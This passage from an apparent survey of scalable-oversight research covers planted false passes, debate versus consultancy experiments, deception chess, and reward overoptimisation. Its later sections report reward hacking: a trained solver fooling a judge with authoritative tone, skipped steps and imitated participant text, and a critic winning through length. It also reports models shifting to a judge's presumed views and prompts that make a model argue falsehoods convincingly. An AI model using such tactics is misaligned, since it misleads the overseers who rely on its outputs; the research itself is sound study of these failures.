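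A difference is not always a mistake, because the task description may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the tasks define success loosely. Assuming the sample was typical, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' success rates by just over six percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) had earlier checked an older system on the same benchmark, and classed 12.5% of its passing fixes as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete.

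### Measuring the search with planted false passes

Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither found any difference between the two versions, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. CoverUp produced tests for 40 of the patches. Pynguin crashed or otherwise failed on most of them and produced tests for only three, so its result was little evidence that the patches were correct.

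An experimenter can discover such weaknesses beforehand by planting false passes and counting how many the search finds:

1. Have people who will not run the search write wrong outputs, using as many different kinds of mistake as they can. Confirm that each one satisfies the target and that the answer key marks it wrong.
2. Mix them with correct outputs that also satisfy the target, and remove anything that shows which is which.
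3. Run the search with the same time and computing budget as in the real test.
4. For each kind of mistake, count how many planted outputs the search caught. Also count how many correct outputs it flagged.

Suppose the search catches 18 of 20 programs that stop one step too early, but only 1 of 20 that misread the task. If it then finds nothing in a new batch of programs, that is good evidence against the first kind of mistake and almost none against the second. Reporting only the combined figure, 19 of 40, would hide this difference. Any bound on the false-pass rate calculated from these counts also depends on the number of questions.

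This procedure suits a search that inspects existing outputs. When the search has to invent wrong outputs, the experimenter can instead deliberately leave a gap in the target. For sorting, the experimenter could start with the complete specification and delete the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. A competent search should then produce something like 1, 1, 1.

Wang and colleagues planted no wrong patches, but their figures still give a rough measure of how many PatchDiff catches. The full set of developer tests had already shown 68 patches to be wrong, and PatchDiff flagged 45 of them, about two-thirds. This rate may overstate how well it would do on other wrong patches, because the 68 all contain mistakes that ordinary tests can catch, and PatchDiff may have flagged some of them for a harmless difference while missing the actual fault.

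A language model that criticises another model's answers can also be used to search for wrong ones, but how well this works depends on which models are paired. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five pairings. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no measurable improvement. If such a critic finds no fault with an answer, that is little evidence that the answer is correct.

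### Adding a condition and searching again

After each false pass, the tester can add a condition that excludes it and search again. In the sorting example, this process ended after two additions because the conditions then fully defined sorting.

The search for wrong outputs that satisfy the CCS target has not ended. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to exclude the probe that always gives 0.5, and subtracted average activations to hide the final "Yes" or "No" from the probe. Farquhar and colleagues then found that a probe could satisfy the target by detecting random words or Alice's opinions. In response, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting the average within each cluster, which should remove a prominent distraction such as a planted word. Canavan and colleagues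 tried this on some of their tests and saw no reason to change their conclusions.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same problem. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and a person's beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions as the truth. A new condition might exclude "Banana" and "Shed" but still allow a probe that outputs a simulated person's opinion. This is a conjecture, and a condition that separates the model's own knowledge from the beliefs it simulates would refute it.

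The repairs can also fit the known examples too closely. A programmer who sees only the empty list might add the rule "the output must not be empty", which rejects that example but still accepts a list with a single item. If the experimenter then repeats the search, or tests the new rule on the examples that inspired it, the target will look better than it is. Wang and colleagues suggest adding PatchDiff's tests to the benchmark. That would catch the same mistakes again, but those tests came from the patches of three tools, and a new tool may make different mistakes.

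To guard against this, the experimenter can set aside some false passes, including every example of certain kinds of mistake, and write the conditions without looking at them. If the repaired target rejects the examples that prompted the repair but accepts most of those set aside, the repair was too narrow. A new searcher who knows the added conditions should then try to get around them. The experimenter also needs to score a varied set of correct outputs after each repair, because a condition can reject those too, as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

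## Setting up an adversarial game with honest and dishonest players

A written condition can only exclude mistakes that somebody anticipated. In a debate, an opponent examines each answer as it comes up and earns a reward for showing the judge what is wrong with it.

In the earlier dispute over whether a story character attended a party, a player who falsely claims that he did must explain away every passage that places him elsewhere, while the opponent needs to quote only one. If every false answer has a weakness like this, and a competent opponent can find it and make the judge see it, then a player who defends a false answer will lose, so the judge's verdict would force answers to be correct.

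An experimenter can test this using questions whose correct answers are known. One player defends the correct answer, the other defends a wrong one, and the experimenter counts how often the judge picks the wrong answer. In the simplest version, the players are people or already trained language models, and they receive no training during the experiment. Each time the judge picks the wrong answer, it counts as a false pass, at least with that opponent and judge.

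The count depends on how well both players argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) read the transcript of every debate in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. A more skilled honest player might have won those debates. A wrong answer may also lose only because the dishonest player defends it badly.

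### Choosing the answers and the sides

Experimenters have obtained wrong answers in several ways. Khan and colleagues used QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long stories, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong option. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies. Elasky and colleagues had a model attempt each problem and used its mistakes as the wrong answers.

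None of these methods lets the dishonest player look for the falsehood that is easiest to defend, as an optimised system would. Suppose a question has five wrong answers, and each independently has a 20% chance of being one that would beat the truth. If the experimenter assigns one at random, it will win 20% of the time. A player who could find out in advance which answers would win would succeed on $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their assigned statements measure the average case rather than the worst. To get closer to the worst case, an experimenter could let the dishonest player try several wrong answers on a copy of the judge and enter the debate with the most successful one.

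Assigning sides to the players guarantees that one of them defends a falsehood on every question. If the players choose their sides, capable models will mostly pick the correct answer, leaving few falsehoods to study. Free choice is closer to how developers would use the system, though, and it can reveal whether a player switches to a false answer because the judge is more likely to accept it.

Elasky and colleagues let the players choose what to argue. A *proposer* solves the problem and defends its solution, and a *critic* decides whether to agree with it. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. Neither player has to argue for something it would reject, but both can agree on a wrong answer, which leaves the judge without an opposing argument.

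### Turns, word limits and quotations

Khan and colleagues ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. If debaters speak in sequence instead, the second speaker gets an extra chance to reply and the final word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both kinds of debate between four language models. In the sequential debates, the second speaker won far more than half the time in all but one match-up. If the dishonest player always spoke second, this advantage would look like skill at lying.

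Language-model judges tend to favour longer arguments and arguments in a particular position. Khan and colleagues therefore limited each debater's argument to 150 words and had each judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. A consultant, who argues alone, could write 300 words per round, so judges read the same amount of text as in a debate.

More exchanges do not seem to help much. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the pairings where debate had helped. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they only read a finished transcript. Neither result covers players trained for the game, who might use the extra turns better.

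The judge also needs some way to check what the players claim. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge but let debaters quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, they say, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it. Their results therefore apply to debates where the evidence can be checked.

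### What to compare the game with

A judge who picks the right answer in 80% of debates may already have known most of the answers, so an experiment needs comparison conditions with the same questions and judge.

| Condition | What the judge receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the possible answers | Measures what the judge already knows |
| Consultancy | Arguments from one adviser, for a side the experimenter assigns | Measures what an opponent adds |
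| Open consultancy | Arguments from one adviser, for a side the adviser picks | Measures how well the judge could do by trusting the adviser |
| Judge with full information | Everything that the players can see | Estimates the best result the judge could reach |

Fabien Roger objected in 2024 to the usual form of consultancy, in which the adviser must often defend an answer that it rejects. If an adviser knows the right answer to 90% of two-option questions and the judge believes everything it hears, the judge will be right 50% of the time when the adviser's side is assigned and 90% of the time in open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its side. A debate that brought the same judge to 76% would look 26 points better than ordinary consultancy but 14 points worse than open consultancy.

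Something similar happened in a real experiment. When Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an error in their code gave the consultant the answer that the weaker judge model would have chosen. After they fixed it, accuracy rose to roughly the level the strong model reached when answering alone, which was higher than the accuracy of open debate.

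Open consultancy is also a flawed comparison, because it works only as long as the adviser tends to argue for the truth. Like the OpenTrust procedure, in which the judge always believes the model, it can score well without giving the model any incentive to be correct. Roger suggested a version that would expose this, in which the adviser writes eight arguments for each of two answers and the experimenter submits whichever of the sixteen the judge finds most convincing. If the winning arguments mostly support true answers, the judge's approval favours truth even without an opponent. If they often support false ones, ordinary open consultancy was accurate because the adviser tended to argue for the truth.

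### Debates about hidden stories

The early experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues ran two of them in 2022 with human debaters and found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues (2026) describe these as short debates without full access to the information.

In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues gave the debaters the whole story and hid it from the judge. Debates between people produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy did. According to Khan and colleagues, debates between language models did not improve accuracy over consultancy at that time.

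Khan and colleagues found a gain with language models the following year. They used the same kind of hidden story, generated 16 versions of each argument, and had a second model select the most persuasive one. The debaters and the language-model judge in these figures were all GPT-4-Turbo.

| Accuracy on two-option questions | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
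| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the full story | 92.5% | about 89% (earlier estimate) |

Human judges given a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story, but the false answer still won about one in eight debates judged by a human and one in four judged by the model. Keeping only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident raised their accuracy to 94% but discarded 35% of the questions.

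The more important result for forcing came from making the debaters more persuasive. Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by combining four language models with different ways of improving their arguments. The model that selected the most persuasive arguments had no access to the story or the answer key, so it selected them only by predicting what the judge would approve of. The debaters then played a tournament, and Khan and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale used in chess.

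Each debater received one rating for arguing correct answers, $E^C$, and another for arguing incorrect ones, $E^I$. When two copies of a debater meet, the ratings predict that the correct answer will win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

If the two ratings are equal, the correct answer wins half the time. If the rating for arguing the correct answer is 200 points higher, that answer is predicted to win 76% of the time. This rating was higher for the debaters in the tournament, and the gap grew as they became more persuasive overall. When copies of the same debater then argued over a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

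In consultancy, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Debate and consultancy both reward the judge's approval, so the presence of a persuasive opponent seems to have determined whether optimising for that approval made the answers better or worse.

The trend is limited evidence because the experiment cannot fully separate optimisation pressure from general ability. A debater's persuasiveness depended mostly on which language model it used, and a better model also reads the story better and finds better quotations. Sixteen attempts per argument is also mild optimisation pressure. The trend would have to continue a long way before false answers stopped winning, and the data don't guarantee that it will.

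### Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

When a story is hidden from the judge, the debaters can reveal information from it. Kenton and colleagues extended debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, where the judge sees the same problem as the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and improved little on the judge answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that debate works best when the difference in ability between the debaters and the judge is moderate.

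Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in 2026, with 976 programming problems for three pairs and 120 ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles for the other two. They measured how well the judge told correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a score called *macro-F1*. Plain accuracy can flatter a careless judge. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 70% accurate without having checked anything. The F1 score for one class of solutions, such as the incorrect ones, is

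$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number that the judge rightly put in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly put there and $FN$ the number it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the correct and incorrect classes. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution and no critic replied. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts where the judge did some of its own checking, such as working through the solution.

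| Debater and judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
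| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not merely summarise them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained, and the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Neither held in the two pairs that gained nothing, and the judge checked less once it had a critic.

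The gains depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge, who would otherwise do the checking. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, a difference that proposals for AI oversight often rely on. This difference did not explain the gains, because the two pairs without gains had it too.

Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also either both held or both failed in every pair, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The pairs that gained were the most capable overall, and general capability might explain both conditions. An experimenter could separate the two conditions by pairing a judge that checks carefully with a critic no better than itself, and a judge that tends to summarise with a strong critic.

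The critics that led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions did not noticeably increase rejections of correct ones. For an optimisation target, approving fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement, because training would reward each one approved. But these wrong solutions were mistakes by a model that was trying to solve the problem. The result could be different with a player that deliberately looked for wrong solutions the critic would miss.

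### Judges who start with an opinion

A false answer may win because the judge believed it before the debate began. To measure this, Carro and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. They chose ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic airliners once flew, and the rest started with the opposite belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

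People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and became more confident without becoming more accurate. Some of the improvement from debate may reflect the low starting point, because people who guessed badly the first time would do better on average if they guessed again. Even if debate caused all of the improvement, people who read one still chose the false statement more than two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed.

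The human judges of Khan and colleagues had done much better, at 88%. A verified quotation could settle many of their questions, whereas the participants here read competing claims about technology with no source text behind them. Confidence helped in both experiments. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained. (These figures include people who later discussed the debate in groups.)

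Combining judges also helped. Their confidence-weighted votes were correct 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% after. Discussion among the judges brought no further improvement.

Language-model judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about beliefs, most already knew the answers to more than 80% of the questions:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
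| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were too large to attribute to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, would have done better by ignoring the debates.

Carro and colleagues then used prompts to give models correct or false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% after them, so hearing a good defence of the truth made it slightly less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Across both kinds of belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved by about ten and seven percentage points respectively. The paper's title overstates these results by saying that weaker models do not correct themselves, although no model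 corrected most of its errors.

A belief assigned by a prompt may not behave like a real one. The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues note that models may treat these instructions as contradictory. A judge that sticks to the false statement may just be following the first instruction. In an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues that used similar prompts, models playing people with prior beliefs judged more accurately than humans did.

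Groups of identical models did not reliably favour the truth either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in holding the correct belief gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding a false belief switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models the pattern reversed, with lone judges giving up the correct belief 18.7% of the time and switching to it 25.8% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of group was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three.

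Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key.

### Checking the dishonest player

Developers train chat models to be truthful, which can make them poor at playing a liar. When GPT-4 was given ordinary prompts and had to defend a wrong answer to an abstract algebra question, it usually admitted or hinted that the answer was wrong, even when the prompt told it to keep to that answer. Judges can then pick the right answer without following the mathematics, so an experimenter who includes these debates will overestimate how strongly the game favours truth.

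A different series of prompts removed almost all of this behaviour. The model first listed mistakes that could have led to the wrong answer. It then picked one, described exactly how it would produce that answer, and wrote out the solution as if it were a confident student who had made that mistake. In 2026, Carro and colleagues addressed a related worry, that two truthful debaters would gradually converge on the same position in different words, by requiring each to keep to one general line of argument throughout.

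The dishonest player must do more than stay in its role, since a liar can be consistent and still unconvincing. One check is to let it argue alone. If judges who hear only the false side are no more likely to accept it than judges who hear nothing, the player is too weak for its defeats to mean much. Khan and colleagues' debaters seem to have passed this test with human judges, who often chose the wrong answer when a consultant defended it. But they caution that developers had trained these models in ways that encourage honesty, and they leave open whether debate would work on deceptive models.

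An experimenter can also handicap the honest player, for example by giving it one attempt at each argument while the dishonest player uses the best of 16. If the honest player still wins as often as before, its earlier wins are unlikely to be explained by the dishonest player arguing badly. If the dishonest player starts to win, the earlier result depended on both players having the same number of attempts.

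A debater's beliefs may matter as much as the truth of its answer. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues gave four language models 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked every question five times to establish each model's opinion, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the wording changed. All four models won more debates when defending the side they agreed with.

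In most debate experiments, the debater defending the false answer also believes that answer is false. It could therefore lose mainly because it is arguing against its own beliefs, rather than because the answer is false. Suppose the true answer wins 70% of debates on questions where the model knows the answer, and 40% on questions where the model believes the false one. If the model knows 90% of the answers, the true answer wins 67% of all debates, even though it usually loses when the model is wrong. Recording the debaters' own answers beforehand and reporting the two groups of questions separately would show this difference.

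Debaters' higher win rate with the side they believed may not mean that they argued it better. When both players wrote at the same time, the judge (Claude 3.5 Haiku) chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the judge mostly shared the debaters' opinions, they would win more often with the side they believed even if they argued both sides equally well. A separate comparison adds to this doubt: GPT-5-chat, judging single arguments without knowing which side the debater believed, rated those against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

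In the same study, models frequently switched to the judge's presumed side when the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with their own, but rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Letting players choose a side therefore does not guarantee that they argue for what they believe. An experimenter who lets players choose should record their answers before telling them anything about the judge.

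### Advice from liars at chess

Chess offers a way to test dishonest advice without an answer key, because the result of the game shows who was right. A weak player, A, faces a stronger opponent, B, and gets advice from a group of players, C, who are stronger still. Some of the advisers want A to win and others secretly want A to lose. If A can tell good advice from bad, A should beat B, who would normally win.

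The simplest version has one adviser, who is friendly or hostile at random. It resembles consultancy, since nobody contradicts the adviser. A version with several advisers of both kinds is closer to a debate, and A has to choose between competing recommendations on every move.

*Deception Chess* reports a game in which one honest adviser and two liars advised player A, Alex, against a chess program. The organiser, who was the honest adviser, estimated the ratings at 800–900 for Alex, 1500–1600 for the advisers and 1200–1300 for the program. If those estimates were right, Alex would have scored about 9% on average without help. The advisers discussed each move with him in a shared chat, and he won.

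But Alex did not work out whom to trust. He thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had recommended good moves to gain his trust, planning to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the liar never got the chance. At one point the honest adviser supported a queen move that would have been a serious mistake. The liar made up a concern that the queen would get trapped, and Alex played something else. Computer analysis later showed that the queen would in fact have been trapped.

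In a second game, Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated at around 1900 and was short of time. The honest adviser insisted that a capture recommended by one of the liars was a terrible blunder. Max made the capture anyway, lost his queen and then lost the game. Yet he was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying, and when he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other. Because Alex had won while trusting a liar and Max lost despite identifying both liars, an experiment should measure A's results and A's judgement of the advisers separately.

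The organiser noticed that the advice changed as the skill gap grew. Max could follow only a move or two of analysis, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one found it harder to show why his applied. Honest advisers also had trouble with good moves that looked bad. In the first game, the honest adviser recommended a winning pawn advance, but the others were suspicious of it because it gave up material.

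The organiser ran only these two games, and neither had a comparison condition. A fuller experiment would have A play the same opponent without advice, with only honest advisers, and with a mix of honest and dishonest advisers. If A did worse with the mix than without advice, A would be better off ignoring all advice. Wins and losses are also a crude measure of the advice, because each game contains dozens of decisions and a single blunder can outweigh all the others. A strong chess program could score every recommendation after the game and show how often A accepted a bad one when a better one was available.

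The rules have to limit how freely the advisers talk to each other. If they can answer each move with a countermove, they will in effect play out the position in front of A, who can then follow whichever line wins. That would make lying harder, but only because anyone can test a claim about chess by playing on, which is not possible for many real questions. One remedy is to allow each adviser a single recommendation and one reply to a question from A. Language models with access to chess programs of different strengths could play all the roles, which would make hundreds of games practical, but the results would then describe model judges rather than people.

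## Training on the target while measuring correctness separately

The debaters and chess advisers in these experiments were not trained to win the judge's approval, but developers who adopt a target will train on it. To see how this affects correctness, an experimenter can train a model on the target alone and regularly check its outputs against an answer key.

Checking ordinary samples from the untrained model would understate how often optimisation selects false passes. Suppose that 1% of the model's outputs are false passes that outscore every correct output. Best-of-n then gives a false pass with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% for best-of-100. An experimenter who read 100 ordinary outputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no false passes.

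Selection also removes ordinary mistakes, so accuracy can rise before it falls. Suppose 1% of outputs are false passes that the judge scores at 0.9, 60% are correct and score 0.8, and 39% are ordinary mistakes that score 0.5. Best-of-n then returns a correct output if the draws include at least one correct output and no false pass, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.39^n$.

| Number of draws | Average target score | Accuracy |
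|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.7% |

An experimenter who stopped at five draws would report that the target raises accuracy from 60% to 94%. The target score keeps rising after that, so watching it would not alert the experimenter to what happens next.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers usually measure pressure by how far optimisation has moved the model from where it started. If $\pi_0$ is the original model's distribution of outputs and $\pi$ the optimised one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

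$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and it grows as the optimised model concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the original model's outputs that score below the chosen one. With a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the best of $n$ draws, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The divergence is therefore

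$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.40 for best-of-10, 3.62 for best-of-100 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. Once $n$ is large, multiplying the number of draws by ten adds only about 2.3.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same score and that the same output rarely appears twice among the draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that without these assumptions the formula is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), but the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases.

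Ties are common in practice, since a pass/fail test has only two possible scores and the example in the table has only three. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the true divergence at 100 draws is about 2.45, while the formula gives 3.62.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different optimisers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting its score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the target score, the two optimisers looked much more alike.

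### Plotting target score and true quality

The standard graph for these experiments also comes from Gao and colleagues. It plots the target score and a separate measure of quality against optimisation pressure. If quality starts to fall while the target score keeps rising, the model is reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" model in place of human raters because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. They used its scores to label the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller models to predict these preferences. They optimised a language model to score highly on a smaller model and measured the result with the gold model.

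The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the improvement:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the target. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

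Random errors in the target don't explain the fall. Suppose the target score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, which are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of every gain in target score is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the target score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the target model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the target model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

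More training data for the target postpones the fall, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the target and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model and then checked it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks reward hacking. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

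Both studies define the truth as the gold model's preferences, so their curves leave out any errors that the gold model shares with the target. The curves also show average quality rather than how often an answer is wrong. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid both limitations.

### Training a debater against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known final answers, training on half and keeping the other half for evaluation.

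The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

- In the single-player baseline, a *solver* wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The judge gave eight independent verdicts, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour.
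- In debate, a *critic* read the solution and wrote a short criticism before the judge decided. If the solver received a reward of $r$, the critic received $1 - r$. The same model played both roles and learned from both.
- In a third run, the answer key supplied the reward. This estimates how well the model could do if the target were correctness itself.

The key played no part in the first two kinds of run except to measure accuracy.

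| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and the answer-key run that debate covered:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%.$$

This percentage is quite uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences and the answer-key result comes from a single run. The figure would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and about 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues also pooled runs with different settings and treated correlated samples as independent, which they say makes their comparison overconfident.

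They consider what happened after the peak more important than the two extra points. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and the correlation between its verdicts and the answer key weakened. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot know when to stop training.

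For stability, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate for debate a quarter as large as in the single-player run, and only about half of each debate batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the debate solver had therefore been optimised less, which could have delayed reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. The higher peak is some evidence against this explanation. A single-player run with the same reduced learning rate and half as much solver training would test it directly.

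### What the players learned

The baseline solver learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the mathematics. It used authoritative language, skipped steps and added text that imitated other participants in the evaluation. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such imitations, and when it was 60% complete, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though nobody was training the judge.

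With debate, these tactics mostly did not develop, although the solver still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A critic prompted to be honest and confirm correct solutions became just as adversarial as one prompted to argue against every solution, because only a rejection earned the critic a reward.

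The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default when developers train with debate without restricting the players. Their main runs had limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. The limits stopped the critic from dominating but also left it less room to explain a subtle error.

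Other attempts to prevent reward hacking failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the solver hack the judge faster. Requiring numbered steps of limited length lowered peak accuracy, and reward hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline.

To test whether the critic could do better, Kenton and colleagues also kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic's ability to spot errors therefore doesn't seem to be what limits debate. The judge may be too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or it may change its verdict too rarely.

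### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

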